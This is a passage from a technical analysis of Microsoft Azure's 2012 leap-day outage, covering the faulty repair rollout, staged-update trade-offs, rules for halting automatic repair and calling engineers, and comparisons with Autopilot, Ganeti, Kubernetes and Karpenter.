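Here T is the time the server would take to recover by itself, f is the probability density of T, τ is the waiting limit and C is the time a reboot takes. The left side is the rate at which servers that are still silent recover by themselves. If a reboot takes ten minutes, the fabric controller should wait until that rate has fallen to about one in ten of the silent servers per minute. The researchers estimated that the best limit would cut total downtime by 10 per cent.

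This method could not have produced a good limit for leap day. It assumes that the intervention works after a predictable time, but no restart could help a VM with the faulty guest agent. It also treats each server separately. Finally, it assumes that all the VMs on an unresponsive server are already down, but in 2012 the main harm was to VMs that were still running when the fabric controller moved them.

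Counting first timeouts across each cluster would have been more useful than shortening the timeout. In the updating clusters, clean VMs on many servers must have timed out for the first time at about 4:25 PM. If the fabric controller had counted these timeouts, it could have raised the alarm 50 minutes sooner without moving any VMs.

It is less clear how much difference those 50 minutes would have made. The 75-minute delay was about an eighth of the ten hours Microsoft needed to repair a first production cluster. An earlier alarm might have spared some healthy VMs in the clusters that were still healing, but it would not have shortened the time engineers then spent planning, writing and testing a corrected guest agent.

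## Why did the repair of seven clusters cause a second outage?

The repair package Microsoft sent to seven clusters combined an older host agent with an incompatible network component written for a newer agent. Engineers had tried the package on one server without checking whether its VMs could reach the network. They then installed it on every server in the seven clusters at once. At 2:47 AM Pacific time on 29 February, every VM in those clusters lost its connection.

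Engineers successfully rolled out the fix for the rest of Azure in a different way. They ran it in a test cluster, then in one production cluster, and only then sent it to the others.

### The response hour by hour

The times below come from Microsoft's account of 9 March, except for the first dashboard notice, which Sechrist recorded.

| Pacific time | GMT | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 28 Feb, 4:00 PM | 29 Feb, midnight | New VMs begin to fail |
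| 5:15 PM | 1:15 AM | Clusters in the middle of an update reach their thresholds; alarms alert operations staff |
| 5:45 PM | 1:45 AM | First notice on the public dashboard |
| 6:38 PM | 2:38 AM | Developers find the date error |
| 6:55 PM | 2:55 AM | Microsoft disables service management worldwide |
| About 10:00 PM | About 6:00 AM | Plan for testing and release is ready |
| 11:20 PM | 7:20 AM | Code of the corrected guest agent is ready |
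| 29 Feb, 1:50 AM | 9:50 AM | Tests in a test cluster end |
| 2:11 AM | 10:11 AM | First production cluster is finished; the fix goes to all clusters |
| 2:47 AM | 10:47 AM | First blast update disconnects seven clusters |
| 3:40 AM | 11:40 AM | Engineers test a corrected package |
| 5:23 AM | 1:23 PM | Microsoft announces that service management is back in most clusters |
| 5:40 AM | 1:40 PM | Second blast update begins |
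| 8:00 AM | 4:00 PM | The seven clusters are largely working |
| 1 Mar, 2:15 AM | 1 Mar, 10:15 AM | All-clear |

Changing the code was a small part of the work. Developers had the plan ready about three hours and twenty minutes after they found the error. They finished the code 80 minutes later, and testing took another two and a half hours. In the post on SentinelOne's site, Newman thought this was slow for what sounded like a one-line fix. He advised companies to rehearse an emergency release from start to finish, because a team that has never made one doesn't know how long it will take.

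### Why Microsoft switched off service management

Microsoft disabled service management 17 minutes after finding the cause, to stop customers from making their situation worse. A customer who had lost two of six VMs would naturally try to add more. The new VMs would not have started, and each failure could have put another server into Human Investigate. Updating the operating system of a healthy application would have done more harm, because every restarted VM would have needed a new transfer certificate.

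The measure also stopped customers from making emergency deployments, including the common fallback of switching to another data centre by deploying there. Pallmann (2012), an outside Azure specialist whose own customers were offline, pointed this out in *On the Recent Windows Azure Leap Day Outage*.

During the first hours this did them little harm, since a fresh deployment in any region would have hit the same date error. It mattered more after 2:47 AM, because by then some clusters had the corrected guest agent, and a customer cut off in North Europe could in principle have started again elsewhere. But Microsoft restored service management to each cluster only as it received the fix, and announced at 5:23 AM that most clusters had it back.

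Microsoft later promised finer controls, so that it could disable some management functions and leave others on.

### The fix that worked

When Microsoft disabled service management, most clusters had finished or almost finished installing the newest platform software, so they needed only a corrected version of the new guest agent. Engineers tested the fix in the test cluster and, at the same time, on production VMs running several of Microsoft's own applications. They then updated one whole production cluster before sending the fix to the rest. *Windows Azure Cloud Hit By Downtime* (Miller, 2012) also reported that day that Microsoft had rolled the update out gradually.

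The stages were short. Updating the first production cluster took 21 minutes, and Microsoft describes no waiting period before it sent the fix everywhere else. An ordinary update of the host and guest agents took many hours per cluster, so engineers had probably shortened the usual procedure here too. Still, they would have had three chances to notice a serious defect before it could reach most customers.

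The seven clusters received two further repairs, and these differed from the main fix in content, testing and rollout:

| | Fix for most clusters | First repair of seven clusters | Second repair of seven clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | New host agent, corrected new guest agent | Older host agent with the newer network component, corrected older guest agent | Corrected package with the older host agent |
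| Test | Test cluster; Microsoft's own applications | One server, without a network check | VM connectivity and other signs of health |
| Rollout | One production cluster, then all | All servers at once | All servers at once |
| Result | Worked | Every VM lost its network connection | Clusters largely working after 2 hours 20 minutes |

### Seven clusters between two versions

The seven clusters had just begun the platform update when the date error took effect. Most of their servers had the older host and guest agents, and some had the newer pair. Both versions of the guest agent contained the date error, so neither was safe to leave in place.

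Engineers chose to revert to the older fabric controller and host agent, with a corrected version of the older guest agent. They could instead have moved every server forward to the new release with its corrected guest agent. They had to revert the host agent because the older guest agent needed a compatible one.

Newman thought that one build for all clusters might have been better. Most of Azure already ran the new release, and even the seven clusters had started to receive it. Returning them to the old release meant building and testing a second leap-day fix in the middle of the night, for software that Microsoft was about to replace. He acknowledged that "some factor not mentioned" in Microsoft's account might have ruled out a single build.

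Microsoft does not say why it reverted these clusters instead of finishing the platform update. A plausible reason is that most of their servers still had the older software, so reverting should have meant changing fewer host agents. Finishing the update would also have been a larger change to clusters that were already in trouble.

But the evidence available that night favoured the new release. By 2:11 AM, the new release had run with the corrected guest agent across a whole production cluster, while Microsoft mentions only a one-server test of the older combination.

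The way engineers reverted to the older host agent also weakens the case for doing so. Microsoft says the update put the older agent on all servers at the same time, which must have included the majority that were already running it. On those servers, the package replaced a working network component with one that didn't work. If engineers had sent the package only to the servers with the newer agent, most VMs in the seven clusters would probably have kept their connections. Microsoft does not explain why engineers sent it to every server.

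### What the test on one server missed

The host agent was a collection of parts. *Windows Azure Host Updates*, written by Microsoft's Russinovich in August 2012, names two of them, a network agent that manages the VMs' virtual networks and a driver that connects VMs to their disks in storage. Microsoft updated each part whenever a fix or new feature was ready. This was normally convenient, but a package could contain versions that nobody had run together.

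The repair package combined the older version of the host agent with the newer version of the networking plugin, which sets up a VM's virtual network. The two were incompatible, so VMs could start and run programs but could not send or receive anything over the network.

Engineers tested the package on a server that had already received the newer host agent. The VMs started and appeared healthy. It was understandable to check this, since the emergency was about VMs that would not start. But the VMs on the test server had no network connection either, and the test did not check for one. According to Microsoft, engineers overlooked the mismatch in their eagerness to get the fix out.

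The mismatch disabled the network on every server that received the package, so one attempt to open a web page on the test server's VMs would have exposed the fault. Running the same incomplete test on more servers would still have missed it.

Microsoft does not say what it meant by "appeared to be healthy." Azure normally judged a VM's health by the heartbeat its guest agent sent to the host agent on the same server. If that heartbeat did not depend on the faulty plugin, a VM could have kept reporting that it was healthy while no customer could reach it.

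### What the usual procedure would have added

Azure normally protected an application from a bad update by dividing its VMs into groups called update domains. A planned update took VMs offline in only one domain at a time. An application had five domains by default and up to 20 on request. If the web shop from the earlier example had ten VMs split evenly across five domains, an update could interrupt at most two VMs at a time.

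Updating one domain at a time is harder when the update is to the servers themselves, because each server hosts VMs from several applications. Suppose server 1 holds the shop's VM from domain 1 and a bank's VM from domain 2, while server 2 holds the shop's VM from domain 2 and the bank's from domain 1. Neither order of updating the servers matches both customers' domain numbering, but Azure can still update them one after the other. It must not update them together, because that would interrupt two domains of each application at once.

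A Microsoft patent, *Updating nodes considering service model constraints* (Dournov, Smith and colleagues, 2013), describes how software can find servers to update at the same time. Two servers are independent unless they host VMs of the same application in different update domains. The fabric controller builds a group of independent servers and updates them together. As servers finish and leave the group, others can join.

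In another version, the software treats the servers as points in a graph and joins each pair that must not be updated at the same time. It then colours the points so that no joined pair has the same colour, and updates the servers one colour at a time.

When an update required a restart, Microsoft gave VMs up to five minutes to shut down and up to 15 to report that they were healthy again, and a VM was typically offline for 15 to 30 minutes. If each round took that long, five rounds would take 75 to 150 minutes, and 20 rounds would take five to ten hours. Most host agent updates needed no restart, so their rounds could be shorter, but Microsoft still said that updating a cluster took many hours.

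A blast update ignored the domains and changed all servers at once. The shop's ten VMs were spread out so that an update would interrupt at most two at a time, but all ten lost their connections together.

Without human intervention, the usual procedure might still have installed the faulty package on all seven clusters, group by group. When customers updated their own applications, the fabric controller waited for every VM in one domain to report good health before starting the next, but it waited no more than 15 minutes when Microsoft updated servers, so that one application could not delay updates across a data centre. The disconnected VMs also seemed healthy, so a longer wait might not have helped.

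However, people would have noticed the problem, since the dashboard carried a notice about lost incoming traffic within about eight minutes of the actual push. A staged update would have given engineers time to stop after the first group, and applications with VMs in other domains would have kept running at reduced capacity.

A staged update can still cause an outage if its health check is weak, as a recent Azure incident shows. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history*, an update on 30 September 2026 restarted ExpressRoute gateways, which connect customers' own networks to Azure and have redundant instances. The system marked the first instance healthy before that instance had recovered its routing information, then restarted the next. Some customers lost their connections because neither instance could route traffic.

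Microsoft then did repair the wider incident in stages. Engineers started with one region, where they reversed the change that had caused the incident and checked the result. They then completed the work across the other affected regions within an hour.

Engineers doing emergency work can also make one change carefully and another carelessly, as they did in 2012. In December 2025 the internet company Cloudflare was gradually enlarging a memory buffer to protect customers from a critical flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. During that rollout, its engineers switched off an internal testing tool. Cyber Daily reports that this second change went out worldwide all at once and triggered a bug in an older part of the network, causing many web requests to fail. Cloudflare reversed the change after 25 minutes.

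### How many services each outage affected

Sechrist copied out three regional figures for the share of hosted services affected by the second outage: 37 per cent in North Europe, 28 per cent in South Central US and 6.7 per cent in North Central US. For the first outage, Microsoft's dashboard gave only an upper limit of 3.8 per cent.

That limit appears to be worldwide, so comparing the outages requires a worldwide figure for the second as well. Azure had six regions at the time. If all had been the same size and the other three had been unaffected, the second outage would have affected about 12 per cent of hosted services worldwide, roughly three times the limit given for the first. The regions' real sizes are unknown. The outages also differed in severity. Many applications in the first lost only some of their capacity, while in the second, incoming traffic could not reach the affected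 services.

Sechrist gives the time of the regional figures as "2:30 UTC", which can't be right. That is 6:30 PM Pacific time on 28 February, before anyone had found the date error and more than eight hours before the faulty package went out.

Other records agree with Microsoft's time of 2:47 AM. *Microsoft's Azure cloud infrastructure suffers serious outage* (2012), relaying a PC World report, puts the dashboard notice about lost traffic at 10:55 AM GMT, or 2:55 AM Pacific. Redmond Channel Partner gives the same time. CRN's *Microsoft Azure Cloud Service Hit With Worldwide Outage* includes a complaint from a customer who had been offline since about 11 AM GMT.

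Sechrist probably meant 2:30 PM UTC, or 6:30 AM Pacific. The second blast update had been under way for 50 minutes by then, so the share of affected services may have been higher earlier in the morning.

A later retelling by Channel Futures contains two other errors. It puts the push at 2:47 PM, almost seven hours after the seven clusters were largely working again, and it describes seven servers instead of seven clusters, which held about 7,000 servers in total.

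Microsoft's own times also conflict in places. The alarms alerted operations staff at 5:15 PM, but Laing's earlier statement, of 29 February, gives the time as 5:45 PM. That statement may have used the time of the first dashboard notice, which was also 5:45 PM. The notice told customers that they could not carry out service management operations, but Microsoft did not disable those operations until 70 minutes later. Perhaps deployments were already failing because of the date error, or perhaps Microsoft edited the notice afterwards.

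The other conflict is about when service recovered. According to the same statement, it recovered for most customers at 2:57 AM, only 46 minutes after the fix started going to all clusters. This could be true of running applications, most of which had never stopped. It was not true of service management, which came back later in most clusters, or of customers in the seven clusters, where the worst part of the outage was just beginning.

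### Was it reasonable to skip the stages?

Staging a repair makes customers who are already offline wait longer for a package that may have nothing wrong with it. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how many VMs are still healthy and how likely the package is to harm them.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 VMs are down and staging the repair would delay it by 40 minutes. The broken VMs would lose an extra 100 × 40 = 4,000 minutes of service in total. If engineers skip the stages and the package is bad, the 900 healthy VMs go offline too. In the real outage, 313 minutes passed between the faulty push and 8:00 AM, when the clusters were largely working. If the healthy VMs were offline for that long, they would lose 900 × 313 = 281,700 minutes.

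Staging therefore costs less on average if the chance of a bad package is above 4,000 / 281,700, or about 1.4 per cent. In general, it is better to stage when

p > (d × s) / ((1 − d) × L)

Here p is the chance that the package is bad, d is the share of VMs already down, s is the delay from staging, and L is how long a bad package would disconnect the healthy VMs.

Only the 313 minutes come from the outage. Microsoft has not said how many VMs in the seven clusters were down before the push, and the 40 minutes are a guess. They are a fairly cautious guess, given that the main fix took 21 minutes to install in its first production cluster. A longer procedure changes the answer considerably:

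| Form of staging | Assumed delay | Stage if the chance of a bad package is above |
|---|---|---|
| Update one cluster and check it briefly | 10 minutes | 0.4% |
| Update one cluster and observe it for longer | 40 minutes | 1.4% |
| Five update domains with 30-minute pauses between them | 2 hours | 4.3% |
| The usual procedure, if it takes six hours | 6 hours | 12.8% |

The 30-minute pauses are a later Azure practice, which Microsoft's *Handling planned maintenance notifications* describes for maintenance that restarts VMs.

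The blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes an estimate by Capers Jones, a specialist in software measurement, that roughly 7 per cent of repairs introduce a new defect. The share has exceeded 20 per cent in very complex and poorly structured programs. Most such defects are much less serious than the loss of every network connection, but if one in five were that serious, the 7 per cent estimate would put the risk of a bad package at 1.4 per cent, which is the break-even point.

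The leap-day repair was probably riskier than average. Engineers had assembled an unusual combination of old and new parts overnight and tried it on one server. Newman also suspected fatigue, since the push came nine and a half hours after the first alarms, but Microsoft does not mention fatigue.

The calculation favours staging by assuming that the first stage catches a bad package without harming anyone. If the first stage is one of the seven clusters, a bad package still disconnects that cluster, and the break-even point rises from 1.4 to about 1.7 per cent. If nobody checks the network between stages, staging helps much less.

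Other omissions lower the break-even point. Access Control and Service Bus ran partly in the seven clusters, so the bad package also harmed applications elsewhere. Many customers were also down for longer than 313 minutes. Redmond Channel Partner reported that by the middle of the day Microsoft had recovered more than half of the affected hosted services but was still working on the rest at 2:30 PM, and Pallmann's customers were not back until 5 or 6 PM. If the outage is taken to last until 5:30 PM, the break-even point falls to about 0.5 per cent.

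The calculation also assumes that the number of broken VMs stays the same during the delay, which was probably close to the truth. The cluster threshold had stopped automatic healing where it took effect, and customers could not start new VMs because Microsoft had disabled service management. The damage in the seven clusters was no longer spreading quickly, so another 40 minutes would have done about as much harm as the previous 40.

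The engineers therefore had a defensible reason to reject a six-hour procedure at 2:47 AM, but sending the package to all seven clusters at once is hard to defend. They had just deployed the main fix to one production cluster before the others, and doing the same here would have spared six clusters with only a short delay.

### The second blast update

Microsoft quickly built a corrected package and tested it at 3:40 AM, this time checking that VMs could connect to the network, along with other aspects of their health. It began installing the package at 5:40 AM, again on all servers at once. The two-hour wait suggests that engineers were more careful than before, though Microsoft does not explain it.

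The second blast update was easier to justify than the first. Every VM in the seven clusters had already lost its connection, so another bad package could hardly take a working application offline, and each minute of delay now affected all the customers in those clusters.

With the same 40 and 313 minutes, the break-even point is 1.4 per cent when a tenth of the VMs are down and 12.8 per cent when half are. It passes 100 per cent once about 89 per cent of the VMs are down, so by this measure staging is then never worth the delay.

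The measure leaves out the risk that a further bad change might make the servers harder to repair. By then, some had gone from the older software to the newer, back to a faulty mixture, and on to the corrected package. Microsoft found a number of them in corrupted states "as a result of the various transitions". Developers and operations staff spent the rest of the day restoring and checking these servers by hand. At 5:25 PM, according to Redmond Channel Partner, service management was fully restored in North Europe but still unavailable to some customers in South Central US.

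The improvements Microsoft promised afterwards included better tools for recovering servers from such intermediate states, and a recovery order that would put services such as Access Control and Service Bus first. In the published list, Microsoft did not commit to rolling out emergency repairs in stages or to testing a VM's network connection before releasing a repair.

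## When does repeated failure justify calling a person?

A fault that keeps returning on one server can usually wait for a technician in working hours. An urgent call makes sense when the same failure also appears on independent servers, because repairing or replacing individual machines is then unlikely to help. The three-timeout rule counted attempts on a single server, so it could not distinguish between these cases.

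### Two questions about a failure

Recovery software has to find out whether a fault is passing or lasting, and whether the machines that would take over the work have it too. Each combination calls for a different response:

| | Confined to one machine or rack | Shared with the machines that would take over |
|---|---|---|
| **Passing** | Wait or retry | Wait, and space out retries so that they don't add load |
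| **Lasting** | Move the work and repair the machine later | Stop moving work and call a person |

Retrying on the same machine can show whether a fault is lasting, but not whether other machines share it. On leap day, Azure treated a lasting, shared fault as one confined to a single machine.

Further retries add little, as an example with assumed odds shows. Suppose a given server has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hardware fault that stops VMs from starting, and the software all servers share has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault with the same effect. Either fault makes every attempt fail.

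| Where the VM fails | Chance of hardware faults on all these servers | Chance of a shared software fault | Likelier explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server, 3 attempts | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Hardware, 10 times |
| One server, 300 attempts | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Hardware, 10 times |
| Two servers | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Shared fault, 100 times |
| Three servers | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Shared fault, 100,000 times |

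Three hundred failures on one server don't change the odds between a hardware fault and a fault shared by many servers, because either would cause all of them. A single failure on a second server reverses the odds, because two servers would need to have separate hardware faults. In general, a shared fault is q / pᵏ times as likely as separate hardware faults, where p is the chance of a hardware fault in each server, q is the chance of a shared fault and k is the number of servers that fail.

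The conclusion does not depend much on the exact figures. With p at 1 in 1,000, a second failure favours a shared cause unless such causes are rarer than one in a million. The servers' independence matters more. Two servers in one rack can fail together, so the second server should be in a different rack. The VM must also be ruled out as the cause, which Azure's rule did by counting only clean VMs.

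Service healing ran this second-server test every time it moved a VM on leap day, but Microsoft doesn't mention any step where the fabric controller compared the results.

### Counting servers or counting failed repairs

The cluster threshold combined evidence from many servers, but it counted faulty servers rather than failed moves. In a cluster of 1,000 servers with the odds above, an average of one server has a hardware fault at any moment, and there is a 26 per cent chance that two or more do. Two faulty servers somewhere in the cluster therefore prove little. In the two-server test, by contrast, the second server is chosen before anyone knows whether it works.

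The chance of seven or more independent hardware faults at once is slightly below 1 in 10,000, so when seven occur together, a shared cause becomes the more likely explanation. When ten occur together, a shared cause is more than 900 times as likely as independent faults.

A threshold of seven would still be a poor choice, because a power failure in one rack would stop healing when healing was useful. A power failure can produce as many faulty servers as a software fault, but the moved VMs then start normally in other racks, whereas on leap day they all failed again.

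In the earlier worked example, one server entered Human Investigate at 5:15 PM and its four VMs moved to four other servers. All four would have timed out for the first time at 5:40 PM. If temporary problems delayed one start in a hundred, the chance of four independent delays would be 1 in 100 million. A controller that stopped healing at 5:40 PM would have left one server in Human Investigate and four VMs down. With a threshold of 50 servers, the same example ended with 85 servers out of use.

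This check would have helped in the quieter clusters, where healing continued. It would not have raised the first alarm earlier, because the clusters in the middle of an update had already reached their thresholds at 5:15 PM.

### Autopilot's reluctance to call anyone

Microsoft had written about automatic repair well before the outage. *Autopilot* (Isard, 2007) described the software that ran the computers behind the company's web search, in clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines. One aim of the software was to keep as few people as possible on 24-hour call.

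Small programs called watchdogs tested each computer and reported "OK", "Warning" or "Error". A single "Error" put the computer in the Failure state, and Autopilot then chose one of four actions according to the kind of error and the computer's recent history:

| Action | Typical use |
|---|---|
| DoNothing | A single application fault on a computer with no errors for days or weeks |
| Reboot | Repeated non-fatal errors within a short time |
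| ReImage (reformat the disks and reinstall the operating system) | Errors that continue after reboots |
| Replace | Errors that survive the earlier steps, or a fatal disk error at any time |

After a repair, the computer entered a state called Probation, in which Autopilot tolerated some errors at first. It became Healthy again once it had run without errors for long enough. If it stayed in Probation too long, it went back to Failure and received another repair. Technicians collected dead computers every week or two, so even a lasting hardware fault did not require an urgent call.

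The programs that detected faults could not start repairs themselves. They reported to a central component, the Device Manager, which limited how many computers could be under repair at once. Isard gives the example of a faulty watchdog that reports every computer in a cluster as broken. Without the limit, Autopilot would reboot them all at the same time.

Isard rejected alerting an operator to every warning because developers would come to use warnings as a "lifeline" to a human instead of designing software that could react to problems by itself. Even if each of 10,000 computers produced only one warning a year, staff would receive about 27 a day. The second leap-day outage fits Isard's observation that many data-centre failures come from human error, often during an attempt to fix an earlier problem.

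Autopilot's alerts usually drew on information from several computers or components. Support staff received an email or a page when a query across the collected data found a problem in the system as a whole. Autopilot generally handled one-machine failures without people and alerted staff to patterns across machines.

During a staged deployment, Autopilot checked how many computers returned to the Healthy state. If too few did so in time, it cancelled the deployment and restored the old version everywhere. When choosing a repair, however, it looked at the error and history of a single computer.

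Autopilot's approach would probably have failed on a date error like Azure's. It would have rebooted an affected computer, reinstalled the same faulty software and finally marked working hardware for replacement. But the damage would have spread less easily, because all four actions applied to the computer where the error occurred and Autopilot did not move work to other machines. Applications had to provide their own spare capacity, and Isard expected customer-facing ones to keep running, where possible, with half their computers down.

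### Ordering repairs by risk

The number of failures a system should tolerate before calling someone also depends on what it does in the meantime. A few unnecessary restarts of a VM that is already down do little harm, but re-creating a working VM can cause an outage.

Ganeti, an open-source program for managing clusters of VMs, makes this explicit. Ganeti's *Instance auto-repair* (2012), a design document begun six months after the leap-day outage, lists four types of repair from the lowest risk to the highest:

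| Repair type | What it permits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| fix-storage | Replace a failed disk copy | Data loss if the remaining copy is also damaged |
| migrate | Move the running VM to another server | A bug may crash the VM |
| failover | Restart the VM on its second server | Loss of whatever was in memory |
| reinstall | Re-create the disks and install the VM again | Loss of the data on the disks |

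An administrator sets the highest type of repair allowed for a VM, a group of servers or the whole cluster. Each type includes the safer ones above it in the table. If the permitted repairs are not enough, Ganeti stops and records that it lacked permission to go further. If a repair fails, Ganeti may retry it a few times where that is safe. If the repair still fails, Ganeti marks the VM as failed and attempts no more repairs on it until a person or an outside tool has investigated and removed the mark.

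Azure's Human Investigate state had nearly the opposite effect, since it triggered further automatic action on every VM on the server. Ganeti's first version also acted only on VMs whose server was offline or due to be emptied, so one VM's failure to start did not cause it to act on the others.

Ganeti's limit applies to each VM separately, though. If a shared fault made a thousand VMs fail, Ganeti could try to repair each one and record a thousand failures before anyone noticed the pattern.

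Records of past repairs can reveal such patterns. *Toward Automatic Policy Refinement in Repair Services for Large Distributed Systems* (Goldszmidt, Budiu and colleagues, 2009) examined three months of logs from about 2,000 machines at Microsoft. For each kind of repair, the paper estimated a survival curve, which gives the probability that a machine is still usable a given time after the repair. It called a repair successful if this probability stayed high enough for long enough.

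The researchers then trained a statistical model, a form of logistic regression, to use the watchdog signals recorded before each repair to predict whether the repair would succeed. In one case, the model selected 9 of 42 signals and correctly classified 160 of 185 repairs in cross-validation, which tests a model on data left out of its training.

Two of their findings concern repairs that kept failing for reasons outside the machines. One signal alone predicted failure with 98 per cent accuracy, and the engineers traced it to a faulty sensor. Another signal normally indicated an easy problem, but the repairs failed because the repair instructions contained a mistake. More repairs would not have helped in either case. Within two weeks, the analysis improved a system that engineers had tuned by hand for six months.

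A controller can track its own success rate as it works. This is useful because an analysis of three months of logs comes too late for an outage that lasts hours, and a new fault has no history to learn from. If service healing normally succeeds 95 times in 100, the chance of five independent failures in a row is about 1 in 3 million. Such a run is reason enough to stop and call someone, whatever the cause.

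### "Do no harm" as a rule for recovery

The leap-day outage was one of several that led Guo and colleagues to propose in 2013 that, as a general rule, recovery should be secondary to keeping the system alive. When something has already failed, they write, "it may be better not to do something, or even to do nothing", than to risk a catastrophe.

They classify the leap-day case as "misidentified failure scope" because the recovery system treated the servers as faulty. They consider repairs that copy or restart work elsewhere especially dangerous in such cases, since the fault can spread to healthy machines with the work.

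Their other example of this class is a Facebook outage of September 2010. When Facebook's clients found an invalid setting in their temporary storage, they fetched a fresh value from a database. This worked as long as the database was correct, but that day it held the invalid value too, so the clients queried it repeatedly until they overwhelmed it. They then treated its failure to respond as another sign of invalid settings. As a result, they discarded good values even after staff had corrected the original error, and only a complete shutdown ended the loop.

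Recovery can also do harm when the diagnosis is roughly right but too many machines act on it at once. In April 2011, a network fault at Amazon cut storage servers off from the copies of their data. When the network returned, the servers all looked for space to make new copies, and the space ran out, partly because the old copies still existed. Guo and colleagues recommend limiting the number of simultaneous repairs in such cases, on the principle that "slower is faster". Such a limit would have slowed the leap-day failure but not stopped it, because the moved VMs would have failed however slowly they were moved.

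For misidentified faults they propose that recovery software keep track of how it identified each failure, so that it can detect loops. On leap day the loop had three links:

1. More VMs that could not start put more servers into Human Investigate.
2. More servers in Human Investigate led the fabric controller to re-create more VMs.
3. More re-created VMs meant more VMs that could not start.

Guo and colleagues use a standard test for such loops. They mark a link with a minus sign if an increase in one quantity reduces the next. A loop with an odd number of minus signs tends to settle down, while one with an even number reinforces itself. The leap-day loop has zero minus signs, an even number, so it reinforces itself. After a power failure in one rack, the re-created VMs start normally, so the third link is missing.

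To detect the loop while it was happening, the fabric controller would have needed to mark each re-created VM as moved because another VM had failed to start. If the moved VM then failed to start as well, the mark would show that the repair was causing the failures it was meant to fix. Guo and colleagues suggest that the software should then do nothing further. The original fault remains, but engineers can deal with it while the rest of the system still works.

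They doubt this can be a complete solution. They argue that a large distributed system is so complex that recovery software may never have enough information to determine whether it is doing more harm than good. Engineers could model the possible loops in advance, but design documents mostly describe single machines, while the loops involve quantities such as the total number of failed servers. The model would also go out of date as the system changed.

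The researchers tried to infer a model automatically by disturbing a storage system of their own and observing the effects. They found a real connection between zones, a shared queue of requests through which trouble in one could reach another. They also found misleading connections. For example, slowing one machine reduced the load on the services behind it because it sent them fewer requests. Live monitoring can also fail, because the monitoring software runs on a distributed system and can go down with it.

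These doubts matter less for the leap-day case than for the others. A repair system could have detected that moved VMs were failing from a record of why each VM had moved and whether it started, without a model of the whole cloud. Loops that pass through overloaded databases or networks are harder to recognise because their symptoms may appear far from the repair that causes them.

Successful repairs can deserve attention too. Guo and colleagues describe a Google cluster in which a spelling mistake in a configuration file kept one copy of a service from ever joining. The other copies did its work, so the mistake stayed hidden, but the cluster could survive only one more failure instead of two. Guo and colleagues recommend an audit that checks whether each failure the system has recovered from is already known. An unfamiliar but successful repair can go on a list for the next working day,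 which avoids the constant alerts Isard objects to.

### How current systems limit mass repair

Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running software on clusters, now has a partial version of the "do no harm" rule. It calls each server a node and each unit of running software a pod. If a node becomes unreachable, Kubernetes by default waits five minutes and then begins to evict its pods, so that replacements can start on other nodes. The limits in Kubernetes' *Nodes* depend on conditions in each availability zone, a part of the cloud that should fail independently of the others:

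| Unhealthy nodes | Default response |
|---|---|
| Less than 55% of a zone | Evict pods from at most one node every 10 seconds |
| At least 55% of a zone, in a cluster of up to 50 nodes | Stop evictions |
| At least 55% of a zone, in a larger cluster | Evict pods from at most one node every 100 seconds |
| A whole zone, while other zones work | Evict pods from at most one node every 10 seconds |
| Every node in every zone | Stop evictions |

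Kubernetes returns to full speed when a whole zone fails because the purpose of having zones is to move work out of one that has failed. If every node seems to be down, Kubernetes treats this as a fault in its own connection to the nodes. The fabric controller in 2012 had no comparable rule to allow for a wrong diagnosis.

The speed limits alone would give engineers only modest protection. In the 83 minutes Microsoft's developers took to find the date error, Kubernetes could empty almost 500 nodes at the normal rate and about 50 at the reduced one. But Kubernetes does not normally mark a node unhealthy because a pod on it failed, so the leap-day loop would be less likely to start.

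According to AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections*, Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, EKS, is stricter because it treats clusters of up to 100,000 nodes as small. Evictions therefore stop in practically any EKS cluster once 55 per cent of a zone's nodes are unreachable. In tests, AWS occasionally saw pods evicted from one node anyway, because Kubernetes had marked that node for eviction before the zone reached the limit.

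Software that replaces the servers themselves tends to stop sooner. Karpenter, an open-source tool that adds and removes nodes for Kubernetes, stops repairing a pool of nodes when more than 20 per cent are unhealthy. Karpenter's *Disruption* explains that failures on this scale probably share a cause, such as a bad system image, which new nodes would not fix. Karpenter counts a node as unhealthy as soon as the node reports a problem, although it may then wait 10 to 30 minutes before repairing it. In 2012, Azure counted a server towards its threshold only after 75 minutes of timeouts.

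Karpenter also limits repeated attempts on one node. If an administrator has allowed reboots, it reboots a node at most twice in 24 hours and then replaces it. It keeps the count in memory, so restarting its controller resets the count.

Some designs reduce the need for repair during a large failure. AWS's *REL11-BP03 Automate healing on all layers* recommends "static stability" for events such as the loss of a zone, meaning that enough capacity is already running elsewhere. AWS load balancers also "fail open" by default, sending traffic to all servers if none passes its health check. This is sensible when the check itself may be wrong, and it does little harm when there is nowhere better to send the traffic.

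### What it costs to do nothing

Guo and colleagues do not recommend abandoning automated recovery, because customers would then wait for a person after every ordinary fault. Halting repairs can be harmful even when the reason is sound. In December 2025 a GitHub user, clark42 (2025), reported that two of the four nodes in a Karpenter pool had failed together. Karpenter did not repair them because the failures exceeded the 20 per cent limit, and the cluster ran at reduced capacity for more than three hours until someone intervened.

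With the odds assumed earlier, the chance of two independent hardware faults among four nodes would be about 6 in a million, and a shared cause would be about 17 times as likely. It was therefore reasonable for Karpenter to treat a shared cause as likely. Replacement might still have worked, because whatever had affected both old nodes might not have affected a new one. clark42 does not identify the cause.

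A Karpenter contributor replied that the limit exists to block repairs during large outages, and suggested different limits for clusters of different sizes. Amazon's managed node groups already apply the 20 per cent limit only when a group has more than five nodes, and administrators can change the limit, according to AWS's *Automatically repair nodes in EKS clusters*. Karpenter's current rule would still stop repairs in a pool of four nodes once two were unhealthy.

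For a large cluster, halting is better even on weak evidence of a shared fault. Suppose that a rack with 160 VMs loses power and the controller wrongly stops healing for 30 minutes until a person responds. The delay loses 160 × 30 = 4,800 VM-minutes of service. Now suppose that the cause is a leap-day error and the controller wrongly continues. In the worked example, the wave after 9:00 PM would take down another 768 healthy VMs at 10:15 PM, about four hours before engineers finished repairing a first production cluster. The loss would be roughly 184,000 VM-minutes. On these figures, halting loses less service on average if the chance of a shared fault is above about 2.5 per cent.

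If nobody answers the call for three hours, a wrong halt wastes 28,800 minutes, and the break-even chance rises to about 13.5 per cent. A system that stops repairing should therefore notify someone who can respond quickly.

A controller can often try one repair and wait for the result, rather than repair everything or nothing. In clark42's case, one new node would have shown whether replacement worked. Karpenter now normally waits until a replacement is ready before it removes the unhealthy node, so the old node stays if the replacement fails.

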